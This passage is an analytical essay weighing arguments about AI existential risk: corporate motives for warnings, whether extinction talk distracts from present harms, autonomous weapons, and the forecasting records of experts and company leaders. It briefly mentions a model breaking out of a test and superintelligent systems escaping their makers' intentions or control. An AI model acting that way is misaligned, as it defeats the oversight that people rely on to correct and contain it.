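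The theory that companies want regulation to shut out smaller rivals also fits badly with events in California. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a state bill on catastrophic risks that applied only to the most expensive models and left small developers alone. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after lawmakers amended it. Warnings can also be used against the companies that make them. The groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 quoted the companies' own leaders.

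Burry suggests that OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing also strengthens the story that its technology is dangerously powerful. If listing shares and postponing the listing both count as marketing, no decision about timing could be evidence against his theory.

Alexander gives strong evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger to raise money. This evidence hardly weakens Serazio's claim that a sincere warning can still attract investors, but that isn't a reason to think the danger is smaller. There is also little evidence that such warnings do attract investors, since analysts told Axios that investors hardly think about extinction.

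The argument counts more strongly against the idea that company insiders are the natural authorities on AI risk. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender criticises journalists' choice of experts. She says they treat the claims of people in the industry with awe, while ignoring outside critics or presenting them only as sceptics. Employees are worth listening to because they have seen unreleased models, but this gives them no special knowledge of how governments or markets would respond.

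### Whether long-term risks distract from present harms

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to reasoning that always puts them first. By that reasoning, even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any harm to people alive now, so discrimination and surveillance never take priority. Loi and colleagues add that this reasoning suits companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

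This accusation uses the same reasoning that investors use to ignore extinction and, like that reasoning, doesn't cover disasters that people survive. It also doesn't cover safety measures that delay products, such as OpenAI's pause in training, which had an immediate cost.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must first cause certain effects, such as more investment in AI or laws that focus on future systems, and these effects must then draw attention away from present harms. They find little support for either step. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks and signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes.

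Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read those items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result.

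The experiments are good evidence about newspaper readers but not about legislators or donors, who have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Warnings of extinction may not even be a good way to capture the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

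The critics are more convincing when they argue that a remedy for one kind of harm can worsen another. Richards and colleagues give the example of a rule against openly publishing the most capable models. It might keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs may exist. Other measures help with both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, would cover a biased hiring system as well as a model that breaks out of a test.

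Present harms may also make a later catastrophe more likely. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing AI can worsen other existential risks even if nobody builds a superintelligence. It proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It therefore gives a reason to study present harms and catastrophic risks together, but doesn't show how to divide a budget between them.

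### Whether autonomous weapons connect the two concerns

Autonomous weapons seem to belong to both debates, because they can kill people now and they involve giving up human control. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against both autonomous weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence. Even Richards and colleagues, who think a rogue AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, say people should raise the alarm if governments build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They think a flawed, fairly stupid AI in charge of nuclear missiles is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one.

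Richards and colleagues are reassured partly because an AI can't physically attack people unless somebody gives it weapons, so there is a "checkpoint" at which people can intervene. An army that hands control of its weapons to an AI removes that checkpoint, which gives people who fear superintelligence another reason to care about autonomous weapons. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches is therefore a sensible precaution whichever side is right about superintelligence.

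The connection is much weaker for ordinary drones. A drone strike on a farmer misidentified as a soldier may be a terrible wrong, but it doesn't threaten human survival. The objections also differ. People who worry about superintelligence fear a system that doesn't do what its makers intended, whereas the Norwegian committee that proposed excluding autonomous weapons objected even to ones that work properly, because nobody could be held responsible for their decisions.

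Businesses have treated catastrophic AI risk and autonomous weapons as separate subjects. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes loss of control as a risk of the technology, and the dispute over autonomous weapons mainly as a risk to sales. Pension funds that have jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons have made no comparable joint demand about superintelligence.

### Who has forecast AI best

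Forecasting records offer one way to choose between rival experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table adds a result from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

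| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
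| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | July 2025 |

Company leaders' forecasts do much worse under a stricter method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and four had failed. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. This is compatible with Todd's result because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. The ledger's method is more useful to an investor who has to repay a loan on a fixed date, and Todd's to someone planning for the next decade. Five predictions are a very small sample,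 though, and these were chosen for their prominence.

Rapid progress in mathematics and coding also didn't bring rapid change to the whole economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A company that relied on the most accurate forecasts of AI's abilities could still have badly overestimated how quickly its industry would change.

The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether people who forecast well also agree about catastrophe. Its participants were 169 superforecasters and subject experts, whose answers to 38 short-term questions can now be scored. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while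 experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical of every invention. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a formula that continued existing trends.

People's short-term forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about extinction. The superforecasters' failure to predict AI benchmark results is therefore a good reason to distrust their timelines, but only an indirect reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk.

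Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.5%. If recent progress persuades them to raise the chance of arrival to 60%, the risk rises to 3%, although they have learned nothing new about how a superintelligence would behave. They might also raise the 5%, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research, but that is a separate judgement, and people who predict AI test scores well don't necessarily make it well.

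Waiting will not quickly settle how high the risk is. If someone considers yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely, then after ten years without a catastrophe they should still give the 1% estimate a probability of about 48%.
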